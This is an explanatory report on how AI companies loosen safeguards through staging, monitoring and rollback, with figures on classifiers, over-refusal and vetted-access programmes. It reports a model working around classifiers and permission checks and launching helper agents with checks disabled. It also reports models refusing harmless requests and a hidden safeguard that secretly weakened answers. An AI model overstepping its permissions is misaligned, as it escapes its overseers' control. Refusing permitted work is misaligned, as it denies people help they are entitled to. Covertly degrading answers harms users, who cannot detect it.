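# Relaxing AI safeguards safely through staging, monitoring and reversibility

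## What AI safeguards are and why companies relax them

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI model does or who may use it. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use several safeguards on each model and keep adjusting them. Relaxing a safeguard means deliberately changing it so that it blocks less than before. For example, a model may answer questions it used to refuse, or a research hospital may get a version that the public does not. Companies also tighten safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, and Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the new limits apply even to questions that appear harmless.

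### The layers

One layer of safeguards is in the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests, such as for help writing threats to a neighbour.

Companies run safety classifiers alongside the model. These are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as risky. They may flag a request for help securing a home router because it uses many of the terms an attacker would use. When this happens with Claude Fable 5.1, a model on general release, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. This is called a fallback.

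Usage policies are written rules for users. AFP's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behavior against its Claude AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic added a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". These rules only work if the company enforces them. For example, ChatGPT can end a chat in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

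An access tier is a class of users who get a defined set of capabilities and safeguards. Tiers are commonly based on age, so a sixteen-year-old and a forty-year-old can ask ChatGPT the same question about a hunting rifle and get different answers. Tiers can also be based on professional vetting. Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 for everybody and Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has checked. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

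The last layer matters for agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. A coding agent may read every file in a project but have to ask its user before deleting one. Models occasionally get around these limits. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching helper agents with the checks switched off.

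Because the layers overlap, loosening one may change nothing for the user. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with agent software on legitimate biology tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the company's filter blocked 40% of the tasks before they reached the model, and the model declined another 4%. Retraining GPT-5.5 to refuse less would have done little for researchers whose tasks the filter blocked.

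### Four changes that all pass for loosening

A company can allow something it used to forbid. Anthropic did so when it let every Fable 5.1 user search source code for security holes, which the previous model's classifiers had often blocked.

A company can also make a filter more accurate, which is different from relaxing it. A classifier in effect scores each request, and the company blocks requests that score above a chosen cut-off. Moving that cut-off trades false positives (harmless requests blocked) against false negatives (harmful requests let through). Training a better classifier can lower both. Anthropic's first published set of "constitutional classifiers" refused 0.38% of real traffic; the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refuses 0.05% and resists attack better. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds only about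 1% to computing costs, because a first check that uses little computation screens everything and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier.

Outsiders can easily confuse a better classifier with a smaller safety margin, which is the range of probably harmless requests that a company deliberately blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. Anthropic said it made this margin wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than for earlier models. A company can truthfully report fewer false positives after either narrowing the margin or building a better classifier. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it built a better classifier for the model's biology filter. The two changes can be distinguished only by comparing the false-negative rate before and after.

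The other two ways to relax safeguards are to exempt certain users, as with Mythos 5.1, and to give an agent more freedom, for instance by letting it run commands without asking for permission.

Allowing something the system used to refuse, exempting some users from a safeguard, and giving an agent more freedom all add risk even when they work as the company intended, because the system now does things it would not do before, and some of them will go badly. With an exemption, the added risk depends on how well the company vets people and how well those people guard their accounts. With an agent, the added risk comes from the model's own mistakes as much as from anyone's bad intentions. A more accurate filter, by contrast, adds risk only if it is less accurate than its makers believe.

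### How often models refuse harmless requests

The commonest reason for relaxing a safeguard is over-refusal, the refusal of requests that deserve an answer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses, given that the request is harmless. They set beside it a harmful compliance rate, the probability of an unsafe answer given a harmful request. They measured both for 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These four, tested on prompts that sound riskier than they are alongside harmful ones, show how far the two rates can part company:

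| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, effectively zero. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. Some of the refusals are also hard to defend. Llama-3-8B declined to help plan a website for debate about free speech, and when a user said they were proud to be Jewish, it responded with a warning about discrimination.

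Loosening safeguards can still make a model less safe. A correlation across models from many makers compares their training methods, and it doesn't show what happens when one company adjusts one model. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show a trade-off within a single model. Without any added instructions, it refused 0% of the company's harmless test prompts and gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its claude.ai site, over-refusal rose to 0.34% and the harmless-response rate to 99.53%, a large safety gain for a small increase in over-refusal. The trade-off was less favorable in an earlier release. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

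Refusal rates are much higher in specialist fields such as biology. Wintermute and colleagues adapted 61 routine tasks from published biology and wrote 46 fictional ones with a concealed hazard. Across pairings of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and most pairings refused the routine tasks more often. Pairings that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which the researchers attribute to filters that react to alarming words. For example, a routine task about molecules that bind a cobra toxin, which is the kind of work that leads to antivenom, contains the word "toxin", while the hazardous tasks mostly don't contain such words. The researchers warn that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so the 74% figure measures how strict a pairing is, and some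 of those refusals may be ones a careful company would want.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, studied the same problem by holding the task fixed. They wrote 47 protein-design requests in three versions each, identical in form, with a benign, borderline or dual-use target. (Dual-use knowledge or capabilities can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.) Overall refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A more useful measure is the difference between a model's refusal rates on dual-use and benign targets, where 1 would mean perfect separation. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest on this measure, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more benign requests without refusing more dual-use ones. One weakness of the measure is that it counts every refusal of a dual-use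 request as correct, even though those requests were also framed as legitimate research.

For computer security, the best evidence comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user had permission, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. This could mean that people mention permission when they ask for more sensitive help, but refusals also fell when the researchers removed the statement from the refused prompts and asked again. Anyone can type a claim of permission, so models have good reason not to rely on it, and the finding suggests that exemptions have to rest on something the company checks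 outside the conversation.

Audio models seem to refuse harmless requests even more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on queries that only seem harmful, found average over-refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni.

Over-refusal rates of 0% and 74% in the same year come from tests of different systems on different prompts. Anthropic got 0% by testing a model without its production classifiers on the company's own prompts. The 74% comes from a deployed product, with its filters on, given tasks full of words that trigger filters. Rates over all traffic are low because most people ask about nothing sensitive. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at the model's launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A virologist may still encounter fallbacks far more often than the average user.

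### Other reasons to relax, and reasons for caution

Campbell and colleagues also argue that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders inside organisations mostly cannot, so refusing both groups slows only the defenders. Such tools are sold openly. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) describes Abliteration, a Californian startup that removes many of the safeguards from an open-weight Chinese model and advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

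The strength of this argument depends on what the unrestricted model can do. A stricter company's refusal to find a software flaw protects people only if the unrestricted model can't find it either. Anthropic roughly followed this reasoning with Fable 5's security filter, which was meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. By the same reasoning, a safeguard can become pointless simply because rivals' models catch up. For Fable 5.1, the company began allowing anyone to search source code for flaws, but it still blocks searches of compiled programs because that is more commonly an attacker's technique.

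Another reason to relax safeguards is respect for adults. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in October 2025 to "safely relax" ChatGPT's restrictions, he cited the principle of treating adult users like adults and conceded that the old rules had made the product less useful to many people. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* pointed to another likely benefit, paid subscriptions. Both motives can be sincere, but they support the same decision, so the decision alone doesn't show which one led to it.

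One reason for caution is that the company judging whether a relaxation is safe also earns money from it. The company also gets lopsided evidence, because customers complain about a refused question the same day, but it may never learn of a harmful answer. Weidener and colleagues observe that leading developers now compete openly on low false-refusal rates, and that no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work.

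Severe harm is also rare, which makes it hard to detect in advance. If a relaxation leads to a disaster once in ten million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of showing none. Anthropic argues for strictness in biology because of this sort of risk. Wrongly refusing a question about lab results wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but helping with a weapon could kill a great many people, so the average outcome is a poor guide to how strict a safeguard should be.

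Misusers adapt, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated ones make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A low rate of harm in the first month after a company relaxes a safeguard reflects what people had thought of trying by then, and the rate may rise as word spreads.

### Staging, monitoring and reversibility

These considerations suggest that a company will still be unsure when it decides whether to loosen a given safeguard. Staging, monitoring and reversibility are ways to act despite that uncertainty.

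Staging means relaxing a safeguard in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. Monitoring means measuring what the safeguard lets through after each step and what comes of it. Reversibility means that the company can still restore the earlier safeguard or model version soon enough for it to help. Restoring it is called a rollback, and a rollback criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers one. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, recommend practices similar to all three for AI development in general. They list staged release and gradual scaling-up among their controls, want a new decision at each major stage on whether to proceed, and ask developers to track risks and to assign people who can disengage a system that misbehaves.

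Suppose a chatbot has always refused to discuss doses of sleeping pills, and its maker decides to let it answer. Suppose also that nobody has noticed that the new version sometimes agrees, late in long conversations, that a dangerous dose is fine.

A company that relies on staging alone might release the new version to 1% of users in the first week, 10% in the second and everyone in the third. Because nobody examines the conversations, problems in the first week can't stop the release from expanding in the second. Any flaw still reaches everyone, two weeks later than it would have without staging.

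Suppose a company relies on monitoring alone. It releases the new version to all users on Monday, and reviewers find a flaw on Wednesday. Because the company kept no working copy of the old version, the reviewers spend the next month counting dangerous answers while engineers build a repair.

If a company relies on reversibility alone, without staging or monitoring, it can quickly restore the old version but may see no reason to until a newspaper reports a death, months after the change reached every user.

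Together, staging, monitoring and reversibility would let reviewers catch the flaw while only 1% of users had the new version, and let the company switch back that afternoon. Switching back would not help the users who had already read the wrong dose.

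## Moving the line between allowed and blocked requests

The best cut-off for a company's classifier depends on how harmful false positives and false negatives are, and the company can calculate it from those harms with basic decision theory.

### When blocking is worth it

Suppose a classifier puts the probability that a request is harmful at p. Blocking the request does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of one wrongful block. Allowing it does damage only if it was harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of one harmful request getting through. Blocking is cheaper when

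p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Adding p × C_block to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly blocking a biology question wastes $2 of someone's time, and that one in every 100,000 harmful requests that get through leads to an engineered epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. C_miss is then $10 million, and the threshold is about one in five million. A company that believed these numbers should block a question even if it was 99.999% sure the question was innocent.

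If a fake restaurant review does $8 of harm and wrongly blocking a genuine request still costs $2, the threshold is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The company should therefore write the review even if there is a 10% chance that the user has never eaten at the restaurant.

The biology threshold depends on guesses. If one harmful request in a million leads to an epidemic, instead of one in 100,000, the threshold rises to about one in 500,000. No classifier could distinguish between the two thresholds, because nobody has enough confirmed cases of misuse to calibrate one that finely. With thresholds this low, the rule amounts to blocking the whole subject, which is close to what Anthropic did with biology in June 2026.

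The threshold can also move while the classifier stays the same. Falling back to a weaker model lowers C_block, because the user still gets an answer. If that cuts the cost of a wrongful block from $2 to 20 cents, the biology threshold falls tenfold and the company can justify blocking more requests. C_miss shrinks as rival models catch up and misusers gain other options, which raises the threshold.

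The rule leaves out the cumulative effect of wrongful blocks. A biologist who runs into forty of them a day stops using the product, which is a greater loss than the forty times $2 that the rule counts.

### A looser threshold or a better classifier

Imagine a classifier that receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Its maker wants to block fewer harmless requests and can either loosen the threshold or train a better classifier:

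| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, strict threshold | 3,000 | 2 |
| Old classifier, looser threshold | 500 | 15 |
| Better classifier | 500 | 2 |

Most users couldn't tell the changes in the last two rows apart. The looser threshold wrongly blocks 2,500 fewer requests but misses 13 more harmful ones, which may be a good trade for restaurant reviews and a terrible one for pathogens. The better classifier achieves the same reduction in wrongful blocks without any additional misses, because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap less.

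Some overlap between legitimate and harmful requests will always remain, because a student and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence. Verification programmes are meant to tell these users apart.

A company can also change its rules about what counts as harmful. Its false-positive count then falls even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before under the old rules, because the company now wants to answer requests that it used to block on purpose. All three kinds of change occurred in Anthropic's Fable models during the summer of 2026, sometimes in the same update.

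### Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and the new model was better at real scientific work. In one test, the unrestricted version beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for this task. The same skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

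In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Speed was another reason for such a broad block. Anthropic later explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the threshold rule doesn't account for that delay. The crude filter was ready in June and let programmers and lawyers use the model while biologists waited for a better one.

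When a request was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice about the switch. Developers using the API, the interface that connects the model to other software, got a refusal with a reason unless they had turned on the fallback.

An anonymous tester measured the effect in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* by putting 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocks fell entirely on the life sciences and chemistry:

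| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology, a gap the tester emphasized, but with only 15 questions per subject it could be chance. The results also reflect Anthropic's policy more than the classifier's accuracy, because the company had decided to block nearly all biology and the giraffe question fell under that policy.

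Refusals also affected professional evaluators. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback on, meaning Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. On the company's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

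These figures suggest how much a fallback can lower C_block. For exam questions that Opus 4.8 can answer correctly, a wrongful block does almost no harm. The harm is probably greater for long, difficult work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap is only a rough guide because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder.

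### The August update

Anthropic then spent several weeks narrowing the biology block. It first added detailed exceptions for benign uses to the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules. Anthropic then created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

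Anthropic announced on 7 August that, in its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 would now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. It would still hand off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained little, but those requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. A better fallback model reduces the harm of a wrongful block without any change to the filter.

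The update combined two of the changes in the table of imaginary classifiers. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving towards the dual-use region, which means a smaller safety margin. At launch the margin included requests that were almost certainly benign, and the updated filter let many of these through. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 85% came from the better classifier and how much from the smaller margin.

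How much an 85% fall in biology fallbacks reduces total fallbacks depends on the share biology caused. In a product where biology caused half the fallbacks, the update would cut the total by 42.5%. In a coding tool where it caused a tenth, the total would fall by 8.5%, and most users wouldn't notice.

In August, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next model, instead applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if such requests made up nearly all the biology fallbacks at launch. If dual-use research had been a large share, and the filter still blocked it, benign blocks would have had to fall by more than 85% to produce an 85% fall overall.

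The August announcement gives no false-negative rate. The closest it comes is saying that Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, and "generally" could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Fable 5 receives 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. At launch the filter blocks 95,000 requests, including 99 of the harmful ones. After the update it blocks 14,250, which is 85% fewer. If these still include 99 harmful requests, the update let through many more harmless requests with almost no added risk. If they include only 90, the number of harmful requests that get through rises from one to ten. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the figure.

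Reports of actual misuse don't fill the gap. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months of that period, and the report can't show how many operations Anthropic missed.

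Anthropic could have published the share of harmful test requests that each version of the classifier caught, without publishing the requests themselves. It later did something similar for cybersecurity.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

In cybersecurity, Anthropic never tried to block the whole subject. After Fable 5 came back from a suspension on 1 July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers were meant to stop, in four categories:

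| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
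| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

Anthropic sorted cybersecurity activities by whom they help. It prohibits those that help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders use some of them. Security teams, for example, practise evading their own detection tools. Activities in the high-risk group are part of many security professionals' daily work, and only the requester's identity and authority distinguish legitimate work from crime.

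Searching for software flaws falls into two categories, depending on what other models can do. A search that only Fable 5 could carry out is high-risk, but becomes low-risk once several rivals can match it, because C_miss has shrunk. Applying this distinction well requires Anthropic to keep testing its competitors' models and a classifier to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

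Outsiders can use the list to check whether a block was intended. A programmer who can't get help with debugging can see that it wasn't. If the classifier blocks a request for an exploit, it is doing what Anthropic wanted, and better training won't change the answer.

### What the 60% for Fable 5.1 is made of

Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic announced that its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", partly because anyone could now use the model to discover vulnerabilities. Later in the announcement, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. The two measures differ because an intervention can be a correct block.

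Some of the 60% comes from greater precision. Anthropic tested the classifiers on past traffic that another model had graded as purely defensive, such as secure coding, patching and responding to break-ins. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the new safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5's had. This work was already in the benign category, so the drop means the classifiers made fewer mistakes or had a smaller margin around it.

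Another part comes from the newly permitted searches of source code, some of which Fable 5's rules had classed as high-risk. The classifier was meant to block those in July but not in September, so counting the July blocks as false positives that Anthropic has eliminated overstates how much the classifier has improved.

Anthropic didn't publish how much of the drop in interventions came from allowing more requests, so the improvement in the classifier itself could be small or large. Suppose Fable 5's cyber safeguards intervened 100 times, and Fable 5.1's intervene 40 times over the same number of sessions. If 40 of the original 100 interventions were on source code searches that are now allowed, the new classifier eliminated 20 of the other 60, or a third. If only 10 were on such searches, it eliminated 50 of the other 90, or more than half. Anthropic could measure the difference by running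 both classifiers on the same traffic and reporting the change for each of its four categories.

It is also unclear which baseline the 60% is measured against. Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic gave it a stricter cyber classifier to deal with a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The September announcement compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those are the July safeguards, some of the 60% merely reverses a tightening from two months before. The system card reports a significant fall in false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch, without giving a percentage, so reversing the July change can't account for all of the improvement.

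The case for allowing searches of source code for flaws is fairly strong. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and then begin turning it into an attack. Without its safeguards, the model behind Fable 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Claude Opus 5, which already allowed such searches. Blocking them in Fable 5.1 would therefore have denied attackers very little they couldn't get from Opus 5. But the test counts an obvious flaw the same as a subtle one, so it can't rule out that the newer model finds some that Opus 5 would miss.

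But the new model is much better than Opus 5 at building attacks. In the same test, it got full marks on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4. When Anthropic asked the models to exploit known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, the new model succeeded in 98% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 still isn't allowed to write exploits. Anthropic has put the line roughly where the model starts to outperform its predecessors, which is where it would fall under the threshold rule.

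Anthropic also published evidence on harmful requests that the safeguards miss, which it hadn't done when it announced the biology update. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Fable 5.1 also held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked and try again. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the safeguards and obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

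When a classifier catches every example in a test, the test has become too easy to show whether the next version is slightly worse. And since the rules now permit searches of source code, none of these tests counts it as a miss when an attacker uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw. Someone who doubts the cyber relaxation would still have to dispute these results. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and again offers a second version of the same model to vetted organisations, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

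### The safeguard that users couldn't see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards limited help with developing advanced language models without notifying users. It covered requests such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the description in the 319-page system card. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests rather than pass them to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

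Researchers objected immediately, and the day after the launch Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). By 11 June, the company had rewritten the system card to reflect the changes.

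Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison thought it should have dropped it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Anthropic's explanations varied. In the system card, the company said it feared speeding up rivals whose safeguards might be weaker, and the spokesperson added that adversaries of the United States might use Claude to improve their chips.

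Anthropic explained its reasons for secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. The company could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives.

Nobody outside the company could have checked whether there were very few false positives. When Fable 5 blocked a question about giraffes, the user saw the block, and a tester could count 15 blocks out of 15. An engineer who received a deliberately weakened answer about training software would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the subject or that her own idea was bad, so she would have had nothing to report. Users' complaints are one of the main ways a company learns about false positives,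 and a hidden safeguard prevents those complaints where the company's own estimate most needs checking.

A weakened answer can also do more damage than a refusal, because a user who doesn't notice the flaws may build on it for weeks instead of trying another tool. Under the threshold rule, hiding a block raises C_block, so the company should be surer of harm before it acts. Anthropic argued that narrower targeting would make up for this by reducing the number of wrongful blocks, even if each one did more harm. That might have been true if the 0.03% estimate was right and the filter rarely affected the wrong people, but only Anthropic would have known whether those conditions held.

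Even an announced fallback can be easy to miss. According to The Batch, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading.

### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company began training for what it calls safe completions. The model aims to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, even if that is only part of what the user wanted. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method.

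In training, the model loses reward for answers that break the safety rules, and it loses more for serious violations than for slight ones. Among safe answers, more helpful ones earn more. A refusal can still earn some reward if it includes an explanation and a safe alternative. The reward therefore depends on the answer, whereas the older method depended on guessing the user's intentions.

Letting a model choose how much detail to give suits dual-use subjects, where the danger often depends on the level of detail. A general account of how viruses are weakened to make vaccines helps a student and gives a weapons maker almost nothing, while a laboratory protocol might help both. A model that can only comply or refuse has to judge the whole request by its most dangerous part. If it can vary the detail, it can answer the safe part, which lowers both C_block and C_miss.

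OpenAI itself tested safe-completion training in two comparisons. One compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and the other was a controlled experiment in which the models differed mainly in their type of safety training. In both, the models trained on safe completions were safer, especially on dual-use requests, and considerably more helpful, and their failures were less severe. The controlled experiment is the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

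One weakness of partial answers is that the safe part can be hard to separate from the dangerous part. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without added instructions, the model gave harmless responses to harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but gave specific details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders marked many such answers as failures, although the answers discouraged drug use and a public-health worker might well have passed them. The company calls its grading deliberately conservative.

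In another test, simulated users asked for help with a social media campaign that turned out to be deceptive. Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages but declined to produce the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

A model can give a safe completion only if the request reaches it. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's separate filter blocked ten times as many legitimate biology tasks as GPT-5.5 itself declined, and the blocked tasks received no partial answer.

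## Looser rules for verified users

A company that knows who holds an account can answer the same request differently for different people. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a patch has worked. GPT-5.5 writes the exploit for vetted users, but declines for ordinary users and offers them a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. If a vetted user then asks it to run the exploit against a live server, it declines. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, carries out the attack.

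### Why identity can justify a looser rule

In terms of the threshold rule, verification lowers p, the probability that a request is harmful.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100 requests for exploit code comes from a criminal, that a wrongful block costs a professional $50 of work, and that a harmful answer does $100,000 of damage. The threshold for blocking is 50/100,050, or about one in 2,000. One in 100 is well above that, so the company should block everyone. Now suppose the company starts an application process that accepts 90% of professionals and 1% of criminals. If both groups apply at the same rate, the odds that an approved user's request is criminal fall ninetyfold, from 1:99 to 1:8,910. That is below the threshold, so the company should answer approved users and keep blocking everyone else.

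The same vetting wouldn't justify help with the most dangerous work on pathogens. The threshold in the previous section's biology example was one harmful request in five million. If one request in 10,000 were harmful before vetting, about one in 900,000 would be harmful afterward, which is still far too high. A company therefore has good reason to keep some blocks in place for everyone, however carefully it checks applicants.

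### How an account gets looser safeguards

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, describes the verification procedure. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

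Approval applies to an account, so the same person can have looser safeguards on a work account and ordinary ones on a personal account. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, says that dual-use work such as basic break-in tests will "no longer be blocked by default" on one named account.

The email also restricts the applicant to the uses described in the application. But it lifts the default block on dual-use work in general, so enforcing the narrower restriction seems to depend on Anthropic noticing other uses afterwards, which is why logging matters. By default, Anthropic requires approved users to let it retain their data, and people can review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic can then narrow or withdraw access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as specialists accepting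 closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

Anthropic tells approved users to expect some refusals from the model and some blocks from its classifiers. OpenAI dealt with its own model's refusals by training GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security. OpenAI didn't intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

Approval often has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular staff or projects. OpenAI says that in the app for Codex, its coding tool, the looser setting also stays off until the user switches it on.

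### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

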